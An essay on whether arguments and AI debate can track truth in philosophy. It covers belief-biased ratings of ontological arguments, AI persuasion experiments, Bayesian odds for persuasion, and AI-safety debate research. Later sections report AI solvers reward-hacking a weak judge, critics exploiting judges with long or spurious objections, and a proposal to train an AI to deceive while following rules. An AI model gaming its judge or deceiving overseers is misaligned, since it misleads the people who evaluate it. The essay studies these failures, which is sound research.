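The other explanation is that people decide whether to believe in God based on how strong they find the arguments. If so, the ratings show people following the arguments as they see them. It would be odd for someone to think the case for God was excellent and the case against it feeble, and still be an atheist.

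The survey shows only a correlation between belief and ratings, so it isn't enough to decide between these explanations. Both could be partly true, since a theist who was first persuaded by an argument may later rate other arguments too highly.

Tobia also points out that participants saw only the names of the arguments, such as "the argument from beauty." A theist might think of the best version of that argument and an atheist of a worse one, so they would be rating different arguments. The name "argument from evil" is just as vague, since it covers many versions besides the one about the fawn.

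### An argument and its mirror image

Tobia therefore gave everyone the same two arguments, worded almost identically but with opposite conclusions. The argument for God, a version of what philosophers call the modal ontological argument, goes like this:

1. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
2. A being has maximal greatness if and only if, necessarily, it exists and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good.
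3. It is possible that there is a being with maximal greatness.
4. So, necessarily, there is a being with maximal greatness.
5. So there is a being with maximal greatness.

A possible world is a complete way that things could be. A maximally great being would, by definition, exist in every possible world. So if one possible world contains such a being, every world does, including ours.

The argument against God replaces premise 3 with the claim that possibly there is no being with maximal greatness. Such a being would have to exist in every possible world, so if one world lacks it, no world contains it, including ours.

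Given the first two lines, exactly one version of premise 3 is true. Both arguments are valid, meaning that their conclusions follow from their premises, but only one is sound, and a reader can't tell which from the wording. An advocate could use this argument equally well to defend theism or atheism, regardless of which is true.

Tobia recruited 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology through a blog about the philosophy of religion. About 68% were theists, 16% were agnostics, and 16% were atheists. Participants read both arguments, said whether each was valid, and rated its strength from 1 to 10.

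| | Gap between the shares who called each argument valid | Average strength rating of the argument for God, minus that of the argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Theists | 23 points | +2.4 |
| Agnostics | 10 points | +0.4 |
| Atheists | 10 points | −1.2 |

Among theists, 88% called the argument for God valid, but only 65% called the argument against God valid. People also tended to rate arguments as stronger when they agreed with the conclusions, even after Tobia controlled for education and specialization. Specialists in the philosophy of religion showed no sign of being exempt from this pattern.

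The strength ratings could still be explained by philosophers believing whatever the argument they find stronger supports. Suppose a philosopher finds it obvious that a perfect being is at least possible. She may become a theist for that reason, and she will rate the argument for God's existence as the stronger one. Someone who finds it just as obvious that there might have been no such being may become an atheist and will rate the argument against God's existence as stronger.

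Consistency may even require these strength ratings. Given the first two lines, a being with maximal greatness is possible only if it exists. Someone who is 90% confident that it exists should therefore be 90% confident in premise 3 of the argument for God and 10% confident in premise 3 of the argument against. If a strong argument is one with credible premises, the theist is right to rate the first as stronger. But reading it has not changed how confident she is in its conclusion.

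Tobia has some sympathy with this defense but thinks it has a drawback. Philosophers usually assume they can assess an argument on its own merits, without first disclosing what else they believe. If a theist's assessment of an argument should depend on how confident she is, on other grounds, that God exists, two philosophers may have to go through all of their religious beliefs to settle a dispute about that one argument. Tobia also notes that a follower of an ethical theory should be able to recognize a bad argument for it.

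The judgments of validity are harder to excuse, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether either is true. Confidence that God exists should therefore make no difference to them. Advocates of the distortion explanation will regard the 23-point gap as the experiment's best evidence for their view.

Unfortunately, it is also the weakest statistically. With about 44 theists, the gap comes to roughly ten people. There were only about ten agnostics and ten atheists, far too few to establish that their 10-point gaps were really smaller than the theists' gap. The two arguments are also not perfect mirror images. Line 1 leads almost directly to God's existence, while reaching the opposite conclusion takes several further logical steps. This could have made the argument against God look less valid to everybody, whatever they believed. (It can't explain why atheists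 rated that argument as the stronger one.)

The agnostics come closest to van Inwagen's neutral audience, and they rated the arguments about equally, but there were too few of them for this to be very encouraging. Tobia also points out that equal ratings may not be a sign of impartiality. Someone who has chosen the middle position may be inclined to rate both sides moderately, just as a theist may be inclined to favor one.

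The results still matter for AI debate, where people hope a judge can at least check the logic. About a third of the theists, nearly all of them with formal training in the field, called a valid argument invalid. Even if their beliefs had nothing to do with this, they made a mistake about something that can be checked. A computer could have confirmed that both arguments are valid, and a judge of debates would do well to use one, although it couldn't determine whether premise 3 is true.

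To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to start with people who had not yet made up their minds, such as first-year students. They could track the students' beliefs and their ratings of various arguments for a few years, to see whether the ratings predicted later beliefs or changed only after the beliefs did. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, describes the existing findings only as a correlation.

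### Free will and digital people

In *Can arguments change minds?*, Dutilh Novaes divides persuasion by argument into three stages. A person first has to come across a source, then has to decide that it deserves attention, and only then considers what it has to offer. She thinks trust in the source may matter more than the quality of the argument. People who meet an argument against something they firmly believe tend to ignore it, explain it away or dismiss the person who made it.

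Experiments mostly skip the first two stages, getting people's attention and earning their trust. Participants who read Jill's opinion were paid to do so and had no reason to distrust her, so their responses may overstate how much a good argument about knowledge would persuade people elsewhere. But Dutilh Novaes's account of stubborn believers can't be complete, because conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories they already accepted.

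Belief in free will is a useful test because it is a metaphysical belief that most people already hold. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Psychologists had mostly run these experiments to learn how weaker belief in free will affects behavior, so they first had to weaken the belief. According to the science magazine Nautilus, the effect on belief was small and temporary, and the most effective method was a persuasive essay against free will.

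Many of the texts were hardly arguments, so this may not show that metaphysical arguments have little effect. *Automatic or controlled* reproduces a typical pair. The text in favor of free will says that most people believe in it, and that economists and psychologists have shown that personal choices determine most behavior. The text against it says that most people doubt that free will completely determines behavior, and that economists and psychologists have shown that situations determine most of it.

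Both texts appeal to popular opinion and to research that the reader can't check. Neither mentions the question philosophers argue about, which is whether people could act freely if earlier causes determined everything they do. A compatibilist might accept every word of the text against free will. Such texts can show how easily people's stated beliefs change when they hear that experts disagree with them, but not whether people would follow the better philosophical argument.

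A patient AI that answered each person's objections might be more persuasive than a written paragraph. But no published experiment appears to have had an AI argue for and against free will, the existence of God or a theory of time with randomly chosen groups of people. This is surprising, because many researchers have run such experiments on conspiracy theories and moral dilemmas. The closest experiment is about whether a digital person could suffer.

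Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola (2024) asked 400 Americans to imagine future computers that simulate a human body and brain in exact detail. Participants were told that these digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering as biological ones, and then rated that capacity from 0 (none) to 100 (the same as a typical human's). The average rating was 53.7, although the correct answer according to the description was 100.

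About half of the participants then had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming a biological one. The rest had a similar conversation about chimpanzees. Participants' replies were mostly about the capacity to suffer. After the conversation about digital humans, the average rating of digital humans' capacity to suffer rose to 63.7, and the rating of how bad it would be to harm one rose from 44.4 to 56.9. The conversation about chimpanzees had smaller effects. The rating of chimpanzees' capacity to suffer rose from 87.3 to 90.0, but it had less room to rise.

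The experiment shows that an AI can, in a few minutes, shift people's answers to the metaphysical question of whether a perfect simulation of a brain would feel anything. But the result is hard to interpret. The description stipulated that digital humans can suffer, so some participants may have changed their ratings because they finally accepted that premise, without changing their minds about what computers could feel. Before giving their final ratings, participants also saw their earlier ones and an invitation to revise them if their views had changed. The researchers think some of the change probably came from people giving the answer they thought was wanted.

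In another experiment, reported in *Reluctance to Harm AI*, 394 people could earn a little money in a game by "harming" ChatGPT, which claimed that it could suffer. This tested how people respond to a claim, since the AI offered no argument that a computer could have feelings.

GPT-4o argued only one side in Allen and Caviola's experiment, so we can't compare how far each side's arguments shift people's ratings. Some philosophers hold that a computer simulating a brain would not feel pain, just as a computer simulating a storm would not get wet. A chatbot told to defend that view might just as easily have lowered the ratings by ten points.

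## How much a judge learns from being persuaded

Suppose Anna is undecided about whether a simulated brain would feel pain, and a chatbot persuades her that it wouldn't. Then she remembers how often chatbots convince people of falsehoods, and wonders how much her own conviction should count as evidence.

That depends on how often the chatbot would have convinced her if its claim were false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives:

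odds after = odds before × P(persuaded if true) / P(persuaded if false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Anna starts at 50%, so her odds are 1. Suppose the chatbot would persuade her 60% of the time if its claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. If it persuades her, her odds should rise to 1 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, which is a probability of 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

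Those figures are illustrative, but real ones can be similar. In the last of the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, the ratio was about 2 for human persuaders and 1.2 for GPT-5, which was the more persuasive of the two. For a judge who starts at even odds, being persuaded by a person would justify about 66% confidence, and being persuaded by GPT-5 only about 55%.

Anna may still feel 95% sure. The formula treats her conviction as an unreliable indicator of whether the position is true. She can judge more accurately if she can check the argument itself, as she could with the refutation of the verification principle. But if the argument is that simulated pain doesn't hurt because simulated rain isn't wet, she has little evidence beyond how convincing it seems.

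The table shows what happens as a lone persuader improves, again with illustrative figures and a listener who starts at 50%.

| Persuades with a true claim | Persuades with a false claim | Justified confidence if persuaded | Justified confidence if not persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 99% | 98% | 50.3% | 33% |

If a lone advocate can persuade 98% of listeners of falsehoods, it can't do much better with truths. As it gets closer to persuading everyone of anything, its truth advantage, the ratio of its success rate with truths to its success rate with falsehoods, has to approach 1, so a judge learns very little from being persuaded. The advocate's failures become more informative, but they also become very rare.

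If ten listeners were persuaded independently, and each case multiplied the odds by 1.2, together they would multiply the odds by about 6.2, enough to raise even odds to 86% confidence. But if the listeners share a weakness for the argument, as judges can share a bad intuition, each additional persuaded listener adds little evidence.

Two equally skilled advocates can't both win a debate, so greater skill doesn't force the ratio toward 1. If the true side wins a share W of debates, whichever side is true, the ratio is W / (1 − W). A judge who started undecided should then end up with confidence W in the winning side, or 60% if W is 0.6.

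This changes if one thesis is easier to argue, because a win for that thesis is then weaker evidence than a win for its rival. Suppose presentists would win 80% of debates if presentism were true and 60% if it were false. The true side still wins 60% of the time on average, but a presentist victory justifies only 57% confidence in presentism, while an eternalist victory justifies 67% confidence in eternalism.

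### Judges who mostly keep their old opinion

Many judges decide largely on the basis of what they already thought. Suppose a judge follows prior belief with probability c, and otherwise lets the arguments decide and picks the true side with probability q. If prior beliefs are right with probability a, then:

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × q

Suppose a judge's prior beliefs decide 85% of verdicts (c = 0.85) and the arguments decide the rest, favoring the truth 75% of the time (q = 0.75). If the prior beliefs are right half the time, the judge's accuracy is 0.425 + 0.1125, or about 54%. If they are right only 30% of the time, it is 0.255 + 0.1125, or about 37%. Raising q to 0.95 would add just 3 points in either case, because the arguments decide only 15% of verdicts.

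(The AI judge that gave the same verdict on moral dilemmas in about 85% of trials may have had a lower c than this. A judge who ignored prior belief and picked at random would still repeat itself about half the time, so 85% repetition suggests a c of roughly 0.7.)

Carro and colleagues found something similar when they told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false general belief about a topic. After reading a debate, the copies given true beliefs went from 91.4% accuracy to 93.4%, and those given false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Both groups read debates on the same topics, yet each moved slightly toward its assigned belief. Debate changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers more, and the accuracy of its copies with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Where the models held to their assigned beliefs, part of the reason may again be that they were following instructions.

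In the model, judges go against their prior belief only when the arguments determine their verdict, so judges who change their minds deserve more trust. With the figures above, these judges are right 75% of the time if prior beliefs are right half the time, and 88% of the time if prior beliefs are right 30% of the time. A supervisor could count only their verdicts, though fewer than one judge in ten would change their mind.

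A judge's confidence can also help identify correct verdicts. After a debate, 61.3% of the human judges were right, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Confidence is a less promising guide in philosophy, because a confident verdict about God or free will may just reflect what the judge already believed.

### What training for persuasion changes

Developers train or select a persuasion-optimized AI to win judges over, whether or not its claim is true. It can succeed by appealing to what a judge already believes, which raises c. It can also learn to change minds equally well in either direction, which lowers c but pushes q toward 0.5. In that case, counting only the judges who changed their minds would be a poor idea, because the AI can change minds whether it argues for the true claim or the false one.

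*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far presentation alone can move a verdict. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon or extra length. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. Only about 30% of the people who read a debate with a device could say afterwards which side had used it.

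The experiment had too few judges to show that any of the four devices worked on its own, and the researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But 8.6 points is a lot when the true side has only a small lead. A true side that would normally win 60% of debates would win about 51% if only its opponent used these devices. If both sides used them, the effects might cancel out, but an honest advocate would then have to argue manipulatively to keep the lead.

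Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Some of this gap may come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because there were only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

In that experiment, the researchers told the AIs which devices to use. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, shows what AIs learn when training rewards them for winning. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's judgments as rewards for another. Reward hacking means learning to earn those rewards without doing the task well.

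The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the solver, on competition-style mathematics problems. They rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, approved its solutions. This judge had no answer key and did not change during training. When the solver had no opponent, the judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers eventually fell. In terms of the formula, the judge's chance of approving a wrong solution was getting closer to its chance of approving a right one.

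In the debate version, a second copy of the solver criticized each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The judge's verdicts then stayed about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability may matter more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

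The researchers had to restrain the critic to get this result. In early trials, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, which would be a serious problem in philosophy, where many errors are subtle.

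A critic trained with the answer key learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but training it to convey this to the judge was much harder. When the researchers rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge resisted changing its verdict or judged inconsistently. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper discusses, solvers became more accurate but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

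The DeepMind researchers caution that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently. They say the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects without verifiable answers. They could tell that the unopposed model was exploiting its judge only because they had the correct answers. If the model had been writing moral philosophy, the judge's approval would have risen in the same way, and the researchers might have concluded that the model was getting better at ethics.

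### Grading AI philosophers on skill

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan for getting around this. Philosophers, and then AIs, would grade each new generation of AI on its reasoning, whatever it concludes. People would also compare several separately trained AIs and trust them on the questions where they agreed.

In a Chinese-language study, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), philosophy students and scholars rated answers by AI and by philosophy professors without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the AI's average rose from 2.85 in 2023 to 4.35 in 2025, while the professors' rose from 3.45 to 3.91. In 2025 the AI scored higher even on depth and originality, although raters insisted in interviews that AI could not do genuine philosophy. The study had only 16 raters at the start and 12 by the end, and the professors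 were paid about $6 a year, so they may not have done their best work.

Skill may be easier to grade than truth. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of arguments, many of them philosophical, and rated each for qualities such as clarity and how badly it damages its target. One target is a joke argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

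1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that line 1 already contains an "ought." This is a mistake, because line 1 only reports what she believes. A better critique is that line 2 assumes her moral beliefs are correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, three raters gave the better critique between 0.95 and 1 and the mistaken one between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken one 0.9.

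So people can sometimes agree about the quality of a philosophical argument without first agreeing on its conclusion. But the raters' agreement here depends on logic, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some of their ratings are subjective. One person supplied about two-thirds of the ratings.

Under the grading plan, a grade for skill supports a conclusion only if skilled reasoners are more likely to reach true conclusions than false ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case a grader who ignores their conclusions would give them the same grade. A grader who gives the Kantian a lower grade for reaching the wrong conclusion is grading agreement with the grader's own view. Later generations of AI would have the same problem, and they would also have learned what earns high grades.

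Agreement among the AIs would help a judge more if they had reached the same view by different routes than if they had all trained on the same books and been rewarded by the same graders. A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought also points out that recognizing good philosophy isn't obviously easier than doing it.

### Trusting methods with a good record

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of life with superhuman AI, proposed choosing methods of reasoning by their record. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization that runs a podcast, he described it roughly as follows:

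1. Write down rules of good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether you would accept the same argument if it favored your opponents.
2. Train AIs to follow different sets of rules, and see which sets do best on questions with known answers.
3. Prefer a small and simple set, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in the rules.
4. Train an AI to deceive people while following the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
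5. Apply the surviving rules to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

Shulman also suggested testing whether the rules work when the evidence is thin, by having an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 try to forecast quantum mechanics.

This proposal avoids the circularity of graders approving whatever persuades them, because a forecast is right or wrong regardless of what they think of it. It would probably also improve moral arguments that rest on bad factual claims. Shulman's example is the argument that women should be barred from a profession because they don't want to enter it, though a ban would be unnecessary if that were true.

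But two sets of rules can have equally good records on verifiable questions and still disagree about philosophy, and then we can't use those records to decide which is right. Suppose one AI gives up a moral principle whenever it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case, and another keeps the principle and gives up the intuition. They may forecast elections and prove theorems equally well, because neither task involves moral intuitions. Yet the first will reject the total view of population ethics because it implies that a vast population of barely happy people can be better than a smaller population of very happy people, while the second may accept it.

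The evidence that skill carries over to philosophy is mixed. Cooper and colleagues found that generally more capable models agreed more closely with human ratings of the critiques. But letting a model reason at length before answering didn't reliably help. It slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1 and seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 worse. The researchers guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't generalize to conceptual questions. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may do better.

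Bentham's Bulldog, replying to a reader at Forethought, suggested also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. The reader agreed that this was better, but thought people should also ask whether the AIs' methods seem plausible in their own right. Both suggestions would help to tell the two AIs in the example apart, but only by relying on somebody's philosophical judgment, which can be confident and wrong, as Aristotle's was when he defended natural slavery.

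### An experiment with one AI on both sides

Fairly cheap experiments could reduce some of this uncertainty. Researchers could recruit people who are undecided between presentism and eternalism, and pair those with similar starting confidence and education. One member of each pair, chosen at random, would talk to an AI arguing for presentism, and the other to the same AI arguing for eternalism. The conversations would be equally long, and everyone would state their confidence before, right after and a month later.

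If individual belief shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people per group would usually be enough to detect a 5-point difference between the two average shifts. A third group could read a neutral description of both views, to show how much people's beliefs drift just from thinking about the question, but measuring both shifts against that group would take about three times as many people per group.

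As in the moral experiments, equal shifts in opinion would count against a truth advantage, while unequal shifts would only limit how large it could be. If the AI convinced 60% of people of presentism and 50% of eternalism, the true position was 1.2 times as likely to persuade as the false one if presentism is true, and five-sixths as likely if eternalism is. Being persuaded could then raise the odds that a position is true by a factor of 1.2 at most.

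Suppose we repeat the experiment with more skilled models and find that presentism does better with one model and eternalism does better with a stronger one. If either view is true, one of the two models was more persuasive when it argued for the false view. A single result couldn't show this unless we already knew which view was true.

### An experiment with unfamiliar fallacies

Other debates could have an answer key and still be about philosophical reasoning. Take an old argument for fatalism, the view that whatever happens has to happen:

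1. Necessarily, if Anna will sell her house tomorrow, she will sell it tomorrow.
2. She will sell it tomorrow.
3. So, necessarily, she will sell it tomorrow.

The first line is trivially true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Only the connection between the two halves of line 1 is necessary, and the sale itself may be up to Anna. If line 2 said that she will necessarily sell the house, the argument would be valid.

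Researchers could collect several dozen fallacies like this one, along with valid arguments that look similar. Two AIs would debate whether the conclusion follows, with sides and speaking order assigned at random. Researchers would exclude judges who already knew the fallacy. The rest would first say whether they thought the argument was valid, how sure they were, and whether they believed its conclusion. Some would then see a debate, some would hear from a single consultant, and some would get no help. Another group would see a debate between AIs selected for persuasiveness. Detecting a difference of 7 points between two groups would take about 800 judges in each, far more than the 80 or so that Liu and colleagues planned for each rhetorical device.

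If judges were more accurate with a debate than without help, and more accurate still when the debaters were more persuasive, that would be good evidence that argument can show newcomers a philosophical mistake and that the truth's advantage grows with the debaters' skill. If more persuasive debaters made judges less accurate, training AIs to win debates would be risky even on questions that logic can settle. If judges mostly called an argument valid when they liked its conclusion, the debate would measure their prior beliefs.

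Judges who can't recognize an invalid step after an AI has explained it to them are unlikely to do better with a false premise that nobody can check. Even judges who can recognize the step might still miss a false premise about time or morality, so failure would be more informative than success.
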